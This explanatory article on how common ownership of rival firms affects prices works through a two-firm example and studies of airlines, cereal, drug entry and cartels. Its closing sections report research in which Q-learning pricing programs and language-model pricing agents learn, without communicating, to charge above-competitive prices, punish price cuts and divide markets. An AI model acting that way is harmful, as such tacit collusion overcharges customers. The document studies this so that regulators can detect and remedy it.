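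Including customers in the firms' objectives would prevent this harm. If both firms had α = 1 towards each other and counted their customers' gain at half weight, they would produce 8 in total and charge 4, as selfish rivals do. Large investors may have some reason to want this, since a fund that owns airlines usually also owns companies that buy air tickets. In *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, O'Brien (2019) argues that the empirical work is poorly connected to economic theory, and discusses investors who own firms in many industries as a separate problem.

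One-sided concern mostly benefits the rival. Suppose A buys a half share of B's profit but no control over B, and B still maximizes only its own profit. A cuts its output to 2.4, B expands to 4.8, and the price rises to 4.8. A's own profit falls from 16 to 11.5, while B's rises to 23. Including its half of B's profit, A gets 23, compared with 24 if it had bought the share and kept competing as before.

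Unequal weights can also let one owner exploit another. *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access* (2026), a study of the lithium supply chain, describes two partners who each own half of a refiner. One of them also owns all of a competing refiner. Under the formula, the joint refiner has α = 1 towards the competitor, and the competitor has α = ½ towards the joint refiner. With these weights in our example, the joint refiner produces nothing and the competitor charges the monopoly price. The partner with no stake in the competitor then earns nothing from refining, compared with 8 if both firms were selfish.

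### How large the weights have become

In *Common Ownership in America*, Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) calculated how much weight firms in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, would put on one another's profits if they acted in their investors' interests. The average weight rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017. They attribute the rise mainly to index funds and diversification, which have made investors' holdings more alike. Splitting each of the two largest fund managers, BlackRock and Vanguard, into two would have lowered the 2017 average only to about 0.62. If firms had ignored both managers' interests, the average would have been about 0.46.

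Backus and colleagues simulated how such weights could affect prices among eight firms selling similar but not identical products. When they raised every weight in line with the measured average, the ratio of price to cost rose from 1.21 to 1.56 and profits more than tripled. When one firm ignored its rivals' profits, profits rose by only about 70%. A single privately owned or foreign competitor might therefore protect customers from much of the effect.

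All these figures describe incentives that firms may not act on. The average also covers every pair of firms in the index, including pairs that don't compete. Common ownership softens competition only when firms with shared owners are also rivals, so Ederer and Pellegrino, in *A Tale of Two Networks*, combine data on who owns US public companies with a model of which companies compete.

Backus and colleagues doubt the strongest form of the theory because it implies that more than 10% of S&P 500 firms were tunnelling profits to other firms by 2017. The timing also fits poorly. Most of the simulated rise in markups comes after 2010, but one widely cited estimate has US markups rising substantially in the 1980s.

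The theory also has to explain how an index fund's interests would influence the person who sets prices. In *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*, Anton, Ederer and colleagues propose that the influence comes through managers' incentives. Owners with stakes in several competitors have less reason to reward a manager for taking business from the other firms, so they can offer weaker incentives to cut costs. This leads to higher prices even if the manager never thinks about the rivals' shareholders.

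### Airline fares and the problem of cause

The best-known evidence that common ownership raises prices comes from *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018), which followed US airline ticket prices on each route over time. It used an index that adds common ownership to the standard measure of market concentration.

The standard measure is the sum of firms' squared market shares, in per cent, so it is 5,000 for two equal firms and 10,000 for a monopoly. The ownership part of the index multiplies each firm's market share by each rival's share and by the firm's α towards that rival, then adds up the results. For two equal firms with α = ½, this part adds 2,500.

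Among US airlines, the part of market concentration due to shared ownership was ten times the increase in concentration that antitrust authorities presume likely to enhance market power. Fares tended to rise on routes where that part grew. The correlation remained when Azar and colleagues used only the ownership changes from BlackRock's purchase of Barclays' fund business. This is their best evidence that shared ownership raised fares, because BlackRock is unlikely to have made the purchase in response to conditions on particular air routes.

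The difficulty is that the index contains market shares, which change for the same reasons that prices do. Suppose that the two firms in our example have a measured α of ½, but their managers ignore it and maximise their own firm's profit. Only their production costs change:

| Cost per unit, A | Cost per unit, B | Price | Ownership part of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 2,500 |
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 2,041 |
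| 3 | 3 | 6 | 2,500 |

Between the first two rows, the price rises while the ownership part of the index falls, and between the last two, both rise. Either correlation could appear in a market where common ownership has no effect.

Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, re-examined the fares and concluded that the correlation came from the market shares in the index, not from ownership or control. Azar and colleagues replied in *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'* that one of the tests behind this conclusion was faulty. The test was meant to hold market shares fixed, but its measure was strongly correlated with them because the data don't cover the same airlines on the same routes in every period. If the reply is right, the original correlation survives this criticism,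 but it still wouldn't show that airline managers took their rivals' profits into account.

### A test with breakfast cereal

Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021), in *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry*, tested managers' behaviour without relying on a concentration index. The industry suited this test because four companies make about 85% of sales and their ownership varies. For example, the Kellogg Foundation, which does not spread its investment across rivals, owned over 30% of Kellogg's in 2000 and just under 20% in 2017.

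The test has three steps:

1. Use supermarket sales from 2007 to 2017 to estimate how many customers each cereal would lose if its price rose, and which cereals they would buy instead.
2. Calculate the markup that each theory of behaviour predicts, and subtract it from the actual price. The remainder is what the cereal must cost to make if the theory is true.
3. Check whether unexplained changes in this implied cost are related to things that should affect only the markup, such as the features of competing cereals. If the theory is right, they shouldn't be.

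The theory that each firm maximises only its own profit did better on this check than the theory that firms fully serve their common owners. Backus and colleagues then tested whether managers act on only part of the ownership incentive. They could reject any share of 30% or more, but below that they couldn't tell the theories apart. If the full weight were 0.7, a share of 30% would make α 0.21, which in our two-firm example still raises the price by about 13%. The cereal study is good evidence against a large effect in this industry, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

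The simpler method used in the early studies can be misleading. When Backus and colleagues ran similar regressions on the same data, more common ownership was mostly associated with lower cereal prices. They do not give this result an economic interpretation.

### Market entry and cartels

Owners may have more influence over a few large decisions, such as whether to enter a market, than over everyday prices. The American Economic Association's *Shareholder overlap and drug market competition* (2026) summarises a study by Melissa Newham, Jo Seldeslachts and Albert Banal-Estañol of generic entry after drug patents expire. They found that generic manufacturers were significantly less likely to enter a market if they shared owners with the maker of the branded drug. Generic entry can cut the brand's revenue by as much as 90%, so these owners can lose a lot from it.

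In our two-firm example, a monopolist earns 36 before a competitor enters. A selfish newcomer would pay up to 16 to enter. If both firms had α = ½, the newcomer would pay only up to 8.4, because it would count half of the monopolist's 18.4 loss as its own. Customers lose more when the newcomer stays out than when it enters and competes less aggressively, because they pay a price of 6 rather than 5.14.

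Abraham, Ederer and Marvao (2026), in *Common Ownership and Collusion*, compared the weights firms place on their rivals' profits with records of known cartels. Firms with higher weights were more likely to take part in a cartel, and their cartels lasted longer. The weights fell immediately after a cartel broke up. This makes it hard to say whether higher weights lead to collusion or result from it, since colluding firms may acquire stakes to support a cartel and sell them when the stakes are no longer needed.

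The pattern was concentrated in pairs where the firm that valued its rival's profit joined a cartel and the rival did not. Our one-sided example may explain why. When a firm joins a cartel and cuts its output, a rival outside the cartel can sell more at a higher price. This normally discourages firms from joining, but it is a weaker deterrent when a firm's owners share in the rival's gains.

### When stakes make collusion harder

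Firms can also collude tacitly, without any agreement, if each keeps its price high because it expects that cutting it would start a price war. Like other kinds of concern, stakes in rivals make firms less tempted to undercut one another, but they also make the price war a milder punishment. In *Collusive behavior and partial ownership of rivals*, Malueg (1990, journal version 1992) showed that these stakes can therefore make collusion either easier or harder to sustain.

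We can see both results by changing how the two firms compete. Suppose they split the monopoly profit until one of them cheats, and then compete without colluding for ever. The table shows the smallest discount factor δ at which neither firm gains by cheating:

| α | Firms choose output, price = 12 − output | Firms choose output, each extra unit cuts the price by the same percentage | Firms choose prices for identical products |
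|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

With our original demand, the two effects nearly cancel out. Raising α from 0 to ½ cuts both the gain from cheating, from 2.25 to 0.56, and the loss in each later round, from 2 to 0.55.

Malueg's concern applies when each extra unit cuts the price by the same percentage. A price war between selfish firms then costs each of them 26% of its profit, compared with 11% under the original demand. At α = ½, it costs only about 4%, so the stakes remove most of a serious threat. When firms choose prices for identical products, stakes short of full concern can't soften the price war, because the firms can still undercut each other until they make no profit. The stakes then only reduce the temptation to cheat, which makes collusion much easier.

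Customers may not benefit even when stakes make collusion harder. With α = ½ and the original demand, firms that don't collude charge 5.14, which is closer to the cartel's price of 6 than to the 4 that selfish competitors charge.

### High prices without shared owners

Firms with different owners can acquire a common interest by using the same software. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) examines large batteries that sell electricity and leave their bidding to outside companies. When one company bid for several batteries, it bid for each as if it put some weight on the others' profits. Batteries with a different owner accounted for 83% of the effect on other batteries' profits that the companies appeared to take into account. A regulator looking only at ownership would treat these batteries as independent competitors. The same test found no joint behaviour in the separate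 market for services that keep the grid's frequency stable.

Pricing programs can also learn to keep prices high when each one is trained to maximize only its own profit (α = 0). In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues demonstrated this with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program estimates the long-run profit from each price it could charge. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge customers more than competing firms would. They also learned reciprocity, answering a price cut with a temporary price war before gradually raising prices again. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that such collusion depends on when the programs set their prices and what they can observe.

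Q-learning programs often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes how these limits led researchers to test language models, which can set prices from ordinary written instructions without training in the market first. In early experiments by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, models told to pursue long-run profit soon set prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went.

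Language models can also divide up markets. *Institutional AI* reports an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models sold several products and could remember past rounds. They came to specialise in different products without communicating directly. If the two firms in our example competed in two identical markets, each would earn 32 in total. If each took one market instead, each would earn 36 and charge 6, the same price as at α = 1.

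Collusion may be harder for the varied programs that real companies use. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most experiments have used identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets, whereas real companies choose different models, write their own instructions and have different information. In our original example, selfish firms can split the monopoly profit equally only if both have a δ of at least 0.53. If one company's program values future profits less than this, it will cheat unless it gets a larger share.

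A regulator who sees a price of 5.14 in our example can't tell from the price alone whether the firms have stakes in each other or are selfish and colluding. One way to find out is to watch how a firm responds when its rival expands output. A firm that holds back only because of its stake will produce less, because the lower price makes extra output less worthwhile, whereas a colluding firm will produce more to punish its rival. The remedies also differ, because making the firms sell their stakes would not stop programs that have learned to collude without them.
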